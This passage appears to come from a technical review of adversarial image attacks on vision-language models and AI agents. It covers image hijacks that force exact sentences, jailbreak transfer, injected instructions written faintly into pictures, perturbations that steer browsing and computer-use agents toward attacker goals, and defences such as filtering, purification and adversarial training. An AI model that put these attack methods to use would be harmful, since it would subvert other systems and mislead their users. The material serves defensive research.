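Two of these differences, the perturbation budget and the stricter judge, allow a rough estimate of their combined effect. Raising the budget from 8 to 16 multiplied M-Attack's success rate on commercial models by about 3.3. For the stricter judge, we can use results from Haobo Wang and colleagues as a guide. On the 13B version of LLaVA-1.6, M-Attack's success rate fell from 66.6% at a threshold of 0.5 to 31.1% at 0.8 and 18.2% at 0.9, a factor of 2.1 or 3.7. Dividing 73.9% by 3.3 and then by 2.1 or 3.7 gives between 6% and 11%.

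That is still several times the 1% in InstructTA's test. The corrections are only approximate because they come from other models, but the remaining gap is probably due to differences in the target and the surrogates as well as the version of LLaVA. M-Attack depends on details in the target picture, and in InstructTA's setting the attacker has to generate that picture from a sentence.

The 1% therefore doesn't mean that LLaVA was safe, and the 73.9% doesn't show that LLaVA-1.6 is more vulnerable than its predecessor. InstructTA succeeded more often than M-Attack in the same test on LLaVA-1.5, at 4.1%, so M-Attack's higher published rates don't show that it is far better.

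### Tests that would settle more

None of the three main comparisons from 2026 includes InstructTA. A matched test would give it the same photographs, budget and judge as O-Attack, and the real target picture instead of a generated one. The test could also run InstructTA's loss with and without the guessed questions, to show whether they still help when the victim's connector is unknown or whether a group of CLIP encoders has made them unnecessary.

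The headline success rates for O-Attack, IAU-FOA and PRAF-Attack all come from the researchers who designed them. The reruns of M-Attack give that older method some independent support, but the IAU-FOA and PRAF-Attack papers share an author, Xiaojun Jia, so they aren't fully independent of each other. A group with no attack of its own could rerun all three on the same set of images.

These headline rates also depend on a judge model alone. People could read a sample of the caption pairs, without knowing which attack produced them, and decide whether a user would be misled about the picture. This would be most useful for scores between 0.5 and 0.8, where most of the doubtful cases lie. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* provides a useful check by comparing different evaluators, but agreement on a similarity score doesn't establish that a caption would mislead someone.

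Nie and colleagues warn that provider updates and different settings can change a commercial model's answers, and that results for one version don't carry over to others in the same family. It's also unclear which Grok model they tested, because their results are for "Grok 4.3" but their list of model identifiers gives grok-4.1-fast. Researchers can't keep a copy of a commercial model, but they can publish the altered images, query dates and raw captions so that others can at least check the scoring after the service has changed.

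## Can an attacker dictate exact words or actions?

In the tests on commercial models, an attack succeeds if the caption names roughly the scene the attacker chose. An attacker may want more control. Suppose the altered beach photograph appears on a shop's web page, and a customer's AI agent (a program that lets a model click and type for its user) visits the page. If the model describes pastries, the attacker has changed only what the description is about. If its whole answer is "Closed on Mondays", the attacker has dictated an exact sentence. If the agent puts a box of pastries in the customer's basket, the attacker has dictated an action.

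Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues characterise, 20 aim mainly to cause wrong answers and 14 to control the model's behaviour. An attack that changes only the model's description of an image can still do harm, as in the image-moderation tests by Nie and colleagues.

### Raising the probability of chosen words

To dictate a sentence, the attacker needs a loss that depends on each word. With full access to the victim model, the standard choice is

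$$\mathcal{L}(x') = -\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(y_i \mid x',\, p,\, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_i$ is token $i$ of the target sentence, $y_{<i}$ the target tokens before it, and $p$ the instruction. The attacker computes each probability as if the model had already written the earlier target tokens, even if it would have written something else.

The table shows the loss for "Closed on Mondays", counting each word as one token. The probabilities are invented.

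| Token | Probability before the attack | Loss | Probability after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| on | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Mondays | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Whole sentence | 0.00001 | 11.51 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

Unlikely tokens contribute most of the loss. Raising the probability of "Closed" from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, while raising that of "Mondays" from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by only 0.1. After the attack, every token in the sentence has a probability above one half, so a model that always picks the most probable token would write the sentence every time. A model that samples its tokens would write it 43% of the time.

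### Exact sentences with full access

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, applied this loss to a version of LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model. They summed it over 52,000 written instructions so that one image would produce the same reply to all of them. The target reply was a sentence advertising a download from a malicious website. They tested each image on 1,000 new instructions from the same collection and counted only exact matches as successes.

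In a second test, the model had to copy the user's message into a correctly formatted command that would email it to the attacker. The assistant that would carry out the command was hypothetical.

| Budget (epsilon) | Exact sentence | Email command with the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 96% |
| 16 | 99% | 90% |
| 8 | 99% | 73% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |

The email test shows that an altered image can do more than trigger a fixed phrase, because the correct output changes with the user's message. The success rate is lower at a budget of 8 than at 4, even though every image allowed at 4 is also allowed at 8, so the optimisation doesn't always find the best image available.

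Making the model treat a false statement as true was harder. Bailey and colleagues optimised an image to make LLaVA respond as it did to a prompt saying that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. They then asked 20 questions whose answers depend on the tower's location. With no limit on changes to the image, 85% of the answers were consistent with the tower being in Rome. This fell to 40% with a limit of 32 and 5% with a limit of 8.

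No exact-sentence image worked on a model it wasn't optimised on. Images computed on LLaVA had a 0% success rate on BLIP-2, and vice versa. An image computed on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded in 99.8% of cases on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2.

The loss on BLIP-2 did fall, however, from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If this is an average per token, as is usual, the typical probability of a target token rose from 0.7% to between 2% and 5%, which is still far too low to produce a whole sentence.

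### The 2023 attack on Bard

*How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early test on a commercial model, compared two attacks on Bard, then Google's chatbot, using 100 images altered with a budget of 16. One attack pushed each image's features away from the original's on three surrogate encoders. The other raised the probability of a target sentence on three surrogate VLMs.

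The feature attack succeeded against Bard on 22% of the images and the sentence attack on 10%. An attack counted as a success if Bard got the main object wrong, so the 10% doesn't measure how often Bard wrote the target sentence. The feature attack's images also misled GPT-4V 45% of the time, Bing Chat 26% and ERNIE Bot 86%. Bing Chat rejected another 30% of them.

Dong and colleagues suggest that the feature attack did better because vision encoders resemble one another, whereas commercial language models are much larger than the open ones used as surrogates. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't separate it from the effect of using more varied encoders. The sentence attack used BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which normally share one vision encoder, while the feature attack used three different encoders. In a small test on 20 images, the feature attack's success rate rose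 from at most 5% with one encoder to 20% with all three. The variety of encoders could explain much of the difference between the attacks.

### Forty models and very little transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested transfer on a much larger scale, using more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from the Prismatic family, whose members differ in their encoders, language models or training. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with harmful requests it should refuse. The researchers optimised images to do this, using a token-by-token loss over many requests and answers, and let each pixel take any value.

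When 30 of the models were attacked one at a time, the image always worked on the model it was computed on, usually within 500 steps. It worked on no other model, even one with the same encoder or language model. In three separate groups of eight models, images computed on all eight at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

The shared-encoder result contrasts with the InstructTA experiments, where feature-matching attacks worked much better when they used the victim's encoder. An attack on features can succeed with any language model that responds to those features in the usual way, but an attack on output tokens also depends on how a particular connector and language model respond to unusual features.

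Schaeffer and colleagues then tested whether attacks transfer between closely related models, starting with pairs that had the same initial weights and differed in one part of their training. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were, and the attacked model's answers scored about 87.5%.

| How the target's training differed | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
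| Additional training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Three passes over the same data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| A separate first stage that trained only the connector | | no transfer |

Images computed on eight surrogate models closely related to a ninth worked almost as well on the ninth as on the surrogates. They still failed when the ninth was the model with the separate connector stage. An attacker who wants to mislead a commercial model is unlikely to have eight near copies of it.

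Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that transferable attacks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods, which might have produced different results.

### Why does meaning transfer better?

Dictating an exact sentence is harder than dictating its meaning, partly because many sentences can express the same meaning. Suppose an altered image makes an unfamiliar model describe pastries half of the time, with that probability spread evenly over 10,000 possible sentences. Each sentence then has a probability of 0.00005, so an attacker who needs one particular sentence will almost never get it.

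But this doesn't explain the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found, because they accepted any harmful and useful answer, whatever its wording. They suspect that the connector is critical, since the separate connector stage was the only change that completely prevented transfer. That stage effectively gave the connector a different starting point for the rest of its training. The evidence comes from one pair of designs, but it fits the weak transfer between models with different connectors.

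They also suggest that images give the optimisation too much freedom. By their rough count, an attacker who adds 20 tokens of text has at most about $10^{100}$ options, while one who can change every pixel of a 512-by-512 picture has about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. Most images that work on one model may therefore rely on that model's peculiarities.

Feature-matching attacks have a similar amount of freedom and still transfer, so freedom alone can't be the reason. But the successful ones restrict that freedom with random crops, dropout and varied surrogates. It would be worth testing whether the same restrictions help exact text transfer.

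Bailey and colleagues distinguish an image's "data" from "instructions" hidden in it. Feature matching makes a beach look like a bakery to the model, which then describes the bakery as it would describe any picture. To give an instruction the same way, an attacker would have to make the image's features resemble those of a written command. Bailey and colleagues couldn't get the features close enough, probably because of the gap between images and texts in the feature space.

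Zhu's more recent paper, *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), also found that chosen words transfer weakly between models. LLaVA-Next-72B was asked to choose the breed of a cat or dog from four options in each of 500 photographs, with one wrong option set as the attack's target. When the photographs carried perturbations that raised the probability of the target answer on a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, the larger model chose the target in 4.2% of cases at a budget of 8 and 5.4% at 32. Without an attack, the larger model was right 91% of the time, so it would have chosen any given wrong option about 3% of the time anyway.

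But feature matching did no better in this test, at 4.0% and 5.4%, even though Zhu says the two models share a vision encoder. When the attack could change the image after the model's resizing step, the rates at a budget of 32 were 9.4% for the chosen answer and 12.6% for feature matching. Zhu thinks the higher image resolution made transfer harder. The feature attack also used a single encoder and aimed at the average features of a breed, so it was much weaker than the best attacks of 2026. Zhu's results support the finding that exact output transfers poorly, but not the claim that feature matching always transfers better.

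### Writing the words into the picture

An attacker can also write an instruction into the image as faint lettering. Zhu did this within the same pixel budgets, using an instruction to ignore the image and name the wrong breed. The table gives the best result for each kind of attack on LLaVA-Next-72B, including the versions that could change the resized image.

| Budget (epsilon) | Faint text | Perturbation for the chosen answer | Feature matching |
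|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.6% | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 65.4% | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| 32 | 76.6% | 9.4% | 12.6% |

The figures for text are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from 15 combinations of font size and number of repetitions, all tested on the same 500 photographs. The gap is still far too large to come from picking the best result alone.

Both kinds of attack stay within the same budget, but a perturbation relies on how an encoder responds to patterns that mean nothing to people, while faint text relies on the model's ability to read and its tendency to follow instructions. Faint text needs no surrogate model, and it can work on many models because they have all learned to read the same alphabet.

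However, the model has to obey the text as well as read it. Before the main test, Zhu put clearly visible text on a picture of a tiger, telling the model to say hello instead of describing the image. All the tested models could read the text, but the open models with up to 32 billion parameters didn't follow it, while LLaVA-Next-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4 did. Only the GPT-4 models also obeyed a harder instruction to answer as if the tiger were a cat. Models that followed instructions better were therefore easier to control this way.

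### From words to actions

An agent adds steps between the image and the outcome. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 200 tasks in VisualWebArena, a test environment with shopping, classified-ad and forum websites. Each task paired a user's request with a conflicting attacker goal, such as getting the agent to add a product to the basket or post a comment.

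The attacker played a seller who could change only their own listing. In the image tests, they could alter one product photograph, which covered less than 5% of the page, with a perturbation budget of 16.

| What the attacker could use | Agent | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the captioning model | GPT-4V with captions | 67% |
| Weights of the captioning model | GPT-4o with captions | 31% |
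| Four public CLIP encoders | GPT-4o writing its own captions | 19% |
| Four public CLIP encoders | GPT-4o without captions | 10% |
| Ordinary text in the listing | GPT-4o | 40% |

In the first two rows, a small open model captions each picture for the larger, closed one. The attacker uses the exact-text loss on the small model, and the chosen words reach the larger model as ordinary text, so the attack doesn't have to transfer to a model with secret weights. The captions contained the attacker's message in 92% of cases, but the GPT-4o agent reached the attacker's goal in only 31%.

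Without access to a captioning model, Wu and colleagues altered the photograph so that its features in the four CLIP encoders moved closer to those of a target text. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% of them supported the attacker's goal, and the attack succeeded in half as many tasks. The attack was weakest when GPT-4o saw the photograph only as a small part of a screenshot. In a separate simulation, the success rate rose from 13% to 38% when the picture took up much more of the screen, and to 55% when they also removed the text describing the original picture.

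A second model that reviewed the agent's work lowered the captioning attack's success rate from 31% to 25% when the reviewer received an accurate caption. When the reviewer received the altered caption, the rate was 36%. With 200 tasks, the standard error of each rate is about 3 points, so these changes are uncertain.

The success rates don't measure how likely an agent is to be hijacked while browsing. Wu and colleagues chose tasks that the agent could complete when it wasn't under attack, and started each test on the page with the altered listing. Some attacks aimed only to misinform the user about a product's colour or price, so not every success involved an action. However, the attacks on CLIP encoders date from 2024, and current methods might do better.

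An attack on an agent that controls a whole computer can aim directly at the commands it writes. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, studied agents that take screenshots and answer with lines of code for mouse clicks and key presses. The attacker's target $y$ is a complete malicious program in the format that the agent's software executes. In simplified form, the objective is

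$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}\big(F(q(s+\delta),\,p),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon,\;\;\delta=0\text{ outside }R$$

The screenshot is $s$, and $q$ resizes it for the model. The text $p$ includes the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and a record of its earlier steps. The attacker can change only the region $R$, which might be a desktop wallpaper or a picture in a social media post.

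Many agents also use a screen parser, a program that marks buttons and other elements before the model receives the screenshot. The attacker can't compute gradients through the parser, so the method requires the perturbation to leave the parser's output unchanged. It also rounds the changes to whole pixel values and replaces the resizing step with an approximation that has usable gradients.

Aichberger and colleagues report that such patches also work with requests and screen layouts that weren't part of the optimisation, and when the agent encounters them partway through a harmless task. But their method needs the weights of the agent's VLM to compute gradients, so it applies most directly to agents built on open models, whose weights an attacker can download.

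## Does cleaning or checking the image stop the attack?

Nearly every attack described so far depends on small pixel changes reaching the vision encoder intact. A service can therefore alter each incoming image before encoding it, to try to destroy the perturbation while keeping the picture recognisable. It can also try to detect and reject perturbed images. Neither option requires retraining the VLM.

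### How six filters work

In tests published in October 2026, Jia and colleagues applied six filters to images from three attacks, then had six commercial models caption the filtered images. Four of the filters use fixed rules and two are trained networks.

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad to fine. It then rounds the strength $c$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step $q$, which is generally larger for fine patterns:

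$$\hat c = q\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

With a step of 12, if the attack raises a pattern from 0 to 5, rounding returns it to 0. But rounding can also enlarge a change. If the attack raises a pattern from 5 to 7, the rounded value goes from 0 to 12.

Reducing the colour depth rounds the pixel values. At 4 bits, the setting in these tests, each colour has only 16 levels, which are 17 apart if they are evenly spaced from 0 to 255. A value of 120 rounds to 119, and still does if the attacker raises it to 127, but 128 rounds to 136. With a perturbation budget of 16, a pixel that changes by the full amount nearly always rounds to a different level, so this filter is unlikely to do much against the largest changes.

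A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle of the nine values in the 3-by-3 square around it. Suppose all nine are 120 and the attack raises four of them to 136. The median is still 120, but it becomes 136 if the attack raises a fifth. The filter therefore removes changes that vary from pixel to pixel and keeps those that cover a larger patch. It also erases real lines that are one pixel wide.

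Total-variation minimisation looks for a new image $z$ that stays close to the input $x'$ but has smaller differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\min_z\;\lVert z-x'\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}|z_i-z_j|$$

The sum covers pairs of neighbours, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the smoothing. Flattening a row of four pixels with the values 120, 128, 120 and 128 to 124 adds 64 in squared changes and removes 24 in differences, so it lowers the total once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.7. For a real edge, such as 120, 120, 200 and 200, flattening the row completely lowers the total only when $\lambda$ exceeds 80. The filter can therefore smooth away a faint ripple and keep the outline of the dog.

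ComDefend, which Jia co-designed in 2019, compresses the image with one network and reconstructs it with another to remove fine perturbations. DISCO predicts the clean colour of each pixel from features of its surroundings.

### How much of the attack survives

The table gives average success rates on the six models.

| Filter | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
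| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| 4-bit colour | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total variation | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median, 3 by 3 | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

All six filters weaken all three attacks, but IAU-FOA still succeeds more than half the time against the best of them. The simple median filter does almost as well as DISCO and slightly better than ComDefend.

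Filters also look more effective when the attack is weaker. DISCO stops 53% of the M-Attack-V2 attacks that would otherwise succeed, compared with 45% for MPCAttack and only 31% for IAU-FOA. A provider that tested DISCO on M-Attack-V2 alone would overestimate how well it protects against newer attacks.

These results come from 100 image pairs per model, on which all three attacks succeed about 10 percentage points more often than on the larger set of 1,000. If DISCO prevented the same share of successes on the larger set, IAU-FOA's success rate would fall from 75.0% to about 51%. With such a small sample, a five-point drop with JPEG is uncertain for any single attack, but all three show similar drops, which suggests that JPEG helps a little.

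Even when an attack fails, the model may describe the photograph wrongly. If it captions a filtered beach photograph "a blurry pattern of colours", the attack has failed, but the answer is still useless to the user. Measuring how often the filters restore the right caption would also require comparing the answers with captions of the original photographs.

So many images may survive partly because their perturbations contain structures larger than the filters remove. Nie and colleagues amplified the perturbations from several attacks to make them visible. Those from AnyAttack, M-Attack and FOA-Attack looked fragmented or irregular, while O-Attack's showed clearer outlines of objects in the target picture. A 3-by-3 median filter would hardly affect an outline several pixels wide. However, the analysis covered only three image pairs, and nobody has shown that the victim models respond to the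 outlines. IAU-FOA also varies brightness and colour during optimisation, which may make its images less sensitive to other kinds of processing.

### Adding noise to remove noise

Diffusion purification replaces the fixed filter with a model that has learned what pictures look like. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds random noise to the incoming image and then lets a diffusion model remove it. For a photograph $x$ with a perturbation $\delta$, the noisy version is

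$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets its level, as in AdvDiffVLM. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a perturbation of 16 levels is about 0.125. With $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$, the perturbation shrinks to 0.119, while the noise has a typical size of 0.316. The model then removes the noise and, ideally, the smaller perturbation with it.

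However, averaging over many pixels cancels most of the random noise but preserves a coordinated pattern. If 100 neighbouring pixels all carry the same change of 0.119, their average noise is typically only 0.032, so the pattern is still detectable in the noisy image. More noise would hide the pattern better, but it would also hide more of the real picture, and the diffusion model would have to invent what is missing.

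Purifying an image with a diffusion model can also distort it. *CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical analysis in which the purified image can differ from the original by more than the attacked image did. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) notes that a diffusion model trained on natural scenes often distorts faces. The same problem could affect charts and documents, which people routinely give to VLMs.

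### What does cleaning cost?

Jia and colleagues' table of filters gives only attack success rates, so a provider can't use it to weigh the protection against the damage to ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues measured both for DiffPure and for their own method, F3, using an untargeted attack and questions about ImageNet photographs.

| Defence | Ordinary images correct | Attacked images correct |
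|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 23.8% |
| DiffPure | 62.3% | 59.9% |
| F3, limit 24 | 74.7% | 62.8% |
| F3, limit 32 | 72.8% | 65.1% |

With DiffPure, the model is almost as accurate on attacked images as on ordinary ones, but this is partly because DiffPure makes it much less accurate on ordinary ones.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how many images are attacks. If a defence costs $a$ points on ordinary images and gains $b$ points on attacked ones, it raises average accuracy only when the share of attacked images exceeds

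$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

For DiffPure this share is $19.2/(19.2+36.1)$, or about 35%. For F3 with a limit of 32, it is 17% in this test. The share for F3 is 30% on a standard set of 1,000 questions about photographs (VQA v2), where F3 lowers the score on ordinary images from 75.95 to 63.26 and raises it on attacked ones from 24.88 to 54.74. Few services would receive that many attacks, so cleaning every image makes sense mainly where a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, as it might in content moderation.

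Cleaning also takes time. InstructBLIP took about 50 times as long per answer with DiffPure as without cleaning, and about four times as long with F3.

### Purifiers designed for VLMs

F3 adds more noise to the attacked image instead of trying to restore it. It chooses the direction of the noise with the help of the VLM's attention weights, which set how much each image vector contributes to the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks shift these weights noticeably.

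If the defender knew the weights for the original photograph, they could change the attacked image until its weights matched. They don't have that photograph, so F3 adds random noise $r$ to the attacked image $x'$ and uses the resulting weights as a reference. The noise alone barely improves the answers, but it moves the weights a little closer to the original ones. F3 then computes

$$g=\nabla_{x'}\lVert A(x')-A(x'+r)\rVert_2,\qquad x_p=x'-\beta\,w\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

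The function $A$ gives the attention weights for the first word of the answer, and the goal is to match the reference $A(x'+r)$. The limit $\beta$ caps the change to each pixel value, and $w$ scales the change for each pixel. The step has the same form as a PGD step, but the defender takes it instead of the attacker.

In tests on InstructBLIP with a limit of 32, using the reference weights raised the score on attacked images from 24.9 to 46.2 when the sizes of the changes were random. Using the original photograph's true weights, the ideal that the reference is meant to replace, gave 45.9. Because the reference worked just as well, it is doubtful that F3 works by restoring the original attention. The direction of the changes does matter, because undirected noise of the same average size reached only 31.3.

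Zhang and colleagues then used the gradient to set the size of each pixel's change, which raised the score to 54.7. They attribute this to finer control, but the changes also became larger on average: they measured this version using about 95% of the permitted change, whereas random sizes average about half. The table compares the two versions at roughly equal average changes.

| Average change per pixel value | Random sizes | Sizes set by the gradient |
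|---|---|---|
| About 8 | 37.2 | 36.0 |
| About 16 | 46.2 | 45.4 |

The advantage disappears, so the larger changes probably explain the improvement. But taking several small steps instead of one large step improved the score from 36.0 to 45.7 at the same average change of 7.6.

F3 needs gradients from the VLM, so the company that runs the model can use it, but a customer who only sends images to a closed service can't.

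CoDefend takes the opposite approach and trains a purifier on examples. Zhu and colleagues start from InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion that edits pictures according to written instructions. They fine-tune it on pairs of attacked and clean images, so that it learns to follow an instruction to remove adversarial noise. In simplified notation, the network $U_\theta$ learns to predict the noise $\varepsilon$ in a noisy version $z_t$ of the clean image, given the attacked image and the instruction $c$:

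$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon-U_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,x',\,c)\rVert_2^2$$

DiffPure relies only on a general model of what images look like, whereas this network also learns what adversarial perturbations look like. To illustrate the damage the network has to undo, Zhu and colleagues used BLIP-2's vision encoder to encode 121 images from the 2023 attack on Bard. They reported a similarity of 0.340 between the attacked images and their originals.

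CoDefend's other part is a small language model that writes a text prefix for each new question. It learns from short prefixes, found by a gradient search on BLIP and BLIP-2, that help those models answer correctly about purified images. Neither part needs access to the protected VLM, so CoDefend can also be used with closed models.

Zhu and colleagues report that CoDefend also resists attacks that weren't in its training data. But they note that other trained denoisers depend heavily on their training data, and the same concern applies to a purifier trained on pairs. A network trained to remove irregular noise could leave O-Attack's more coherent outlines in place, or treat them as real objects and sharpen them.

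### Detecting altered images

A detector could avoid much of the cleaning, because the service would need to clean only the suspicious images. PIP, an earlier method from the group that developed F3, detects these images by giving the VLM an irrelevant question about the image, such as whether the beach photograph contains a piano, and examining the pattern of attention weights. The user's question doesn't affect the check, so the detector can compare all images under the same conditions.

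MirrorCheck is a detector that feeds the VLM's caption to a text-to-image model, which generates a new picture, and then compares this picture with the one the user submitted. If the VLM describes the altered beach photograph as a table of pastries, the new picture will show pastries and should look very different from a beach.

However, the comparison needs an image encoder, which may be vulnerable too. If the detector uses a version of CLIP, as most attacks on commercial models do, it may score the altered beach photograph and the drawing of pastries as a good match and miss the attack. An encoder trained very differently would be safer.

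False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose one image in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 5% of harmless images. Out of 100,000 images, it would flag 95 attacks and 4,995 harmless images, so rejecting everything it flags would mostly affect ordinary users.

Cleaning flagged images would disrupt ordinary use less than rejecting them. If F3 processed only 5% of ordinary images, it would lower the score on the standard questions by about 0.6 points instead of 12.7. Using it would then be justified if about 2% of images were attacks, rather than 30%. These figures assume that the detector's errors are unrelated to how well F3 works, and that attackers don't adapt to the detector or F3.

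### Why the attacker should know the defence

An adaptive attack includes the defence in the optimisation. If $D$ is the filter, the attacker minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(D(x'),p),\,y_t\big)$$

instead of the loss for the unfiltered image. When the filter has a random component, the attacker averages over many draws, just as InstructTA averages over instructions.

Colour reduction shows how much this knowledge can matter. An attacker who doesn't know about the filter might raise a pixel from 120 to 127, and the filter would undo the whole change. An attacker who does know would raise it to 128, which the filter would turn into 136, doubling the change. An attacker who knows about the median filter can also favour patches over single pixels.

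The IAU-FOA algorithm doesn't include any of the six filters, so the 58.7% success rate against DISCO is best read as the result for an attacker who hasn't prepared for DISCO. A prepared attacker would probably do better.

Some defences can also pass a test without being secure. Rounding and the sign function have a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so an attack that relies on gradients through such a step can fail even when harmful images exist. The tester must then replace that step with a smooth approximation. Zhang and colleagues cite *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) on the need for adaptive tests, and they ran one on F3. The table gives the scores with LLaVA-1.5 as the victim.

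| Defence | LLaVA-1.5, 7B | LLaVA-1.5, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Super-resolution | 26.6 | 27.8 |
| JPEG | 33.0 | 37.8 |
| Random resizing and padding | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| F3 | 60.2 | 62.6 |

F3 clearly does best, but it scored higher under the adaptive attack than the 54.9 it reached on the 7B model under an attack not designed to counter it. Knowledge of the defence can't make a well-run attack weaker, so the higher score is probably due to the adaptive attack's smaller budget, which was 8 rather than 16.

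The adaptive attack also used only a tenth of the default computation. It ran for 20 steps and averaged over 10 random draws, instead of the default 100 steps and 20 draws. The test is evidence that F3 resists a limited adaptive attack better than simple filters do, but a full-strength attack could lower its score considerably.

On image captioning, the task closest to InstructTA's, F3 recovered less. The adaptive attack lowered the CIDEr score from 154.5 to 99.5, and F3 raised it to 116.5, recovering about a third of the loss. F3 adjusts attention only for the first word, which may be enough for one-word answers like "yes" or "brown" but not for a whole description.

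Diffusion purifiers are particularly slow to test because the attacker has to run the purifier at every step. According to Zhang and colleagues, the full adaptive attack on InstructBLIP with DiffPure takes 25 to 38 hours, depending on the processor. This may deter some attackers, but it also discourages researchers from checking whether the defence holds. The obstacle is mainly computing time, since Alotaibi and Ahmed list computing gradients through purifiers in segments among the established methods for attacking image classifiers. Of the four diffusion-based defences in their June 2026 survey, three protect text classifiers and only one protects a multimodal model. The survey's catalogue leaves out image purifiers such as DiffPure, so it doesn't show how many of them have faced an adaptive attack.

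### Does longer reasoning help?

More reasoning didn't consistently lower the attacks' success rate in a test by Nie and colleagues, though a model that reasons before it answers might notice that something in the picture is wrong. The test covered the attacks O-Attack and MPCAttack and the models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, at five levels of effort from no reasoning to extra high. O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort.

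For O-Attack on GPT-5.5, the average similarity to the target caption also rose, from 0.60 to 0.65. In one published example, the attack failed when the model answered directly but succeeded when it reasoned at length. Nie and colleagues conclude that reasoning can even strengthen the attack.

The figures don't support that much. Whole percentages suggest a test on about 100 images. If so, and if the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

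$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64\times0.36}{100}+\frac{0.70\times0.30}{100}}\approx 6.6\%$$

The six-point rise is smaller than one standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 7 points to a rise of about 19. The test therefore rules out a large benefit from high-effort reasoning on GPT-5.5, but not a small one. Using the same images at both levels could narrow this range, but calculating by how much would require per-image results.

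Unsurprisingly, reasoning helps little. If the encoder represents the beach as a table of pastries, the language model can reason only about those features. It can detect a contradiction, such as a dog's ear among the cakes, but a perturbation that removes most traces of the original scene leaves few contradictions to find.

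## Can the model itself be made robust?

A filter tries to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the model. Adversarial training instead changes the model's weights so that small perturbations have less effect on its answers. During training, an attack alters each image, and the model learns to give the right answer about the altered version. For an image $x$, an instruction $p$ and a correct answer $y$, the objective is

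$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x+\delta,\,p),\,y\big)$$

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the correct answer least likely. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the correct answer more likely despite that perturbation. For the beach photograph, PGD might find noise that makes the model write "cat", and the next weight update would make "dog" more probable for that noisy picture.

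The training uses an untargeted attack, but it should also help against targeted attacks. An attack meant to make the model describe a table of pastries fails if the model still describes a dog on a beach.

### Training only the encoder

Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to the pixels. With three steps per image, adversarial training takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training. In a complete VLM, every pass includes a language model with billions of parameters. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual extra computation at five to ten times that of ordinary training. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* criticises the common practice of freezing the encoder during instruction tuning, which leaves the encoder without any defence.

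Two earlier methods reduced the cost by retraining only the vision encoder, starting from a finished CLIP model and using the photographs in ImageNet. Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA in 2022. It is supervised, meaning that it uses the photographs' labels. With $f$ for the image encoder, $g(t_k)$ for the text features of category $k$ and $c$ for the correct category, its objective is

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\,g(t_c))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\,g(t_k))/\tau}}$$

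This keeps a perturbed image of a dog closer to the word "dog" than to the other category names. But it doesn't preserve other features of the picture, such as the beach, which the VLM's connector may need.

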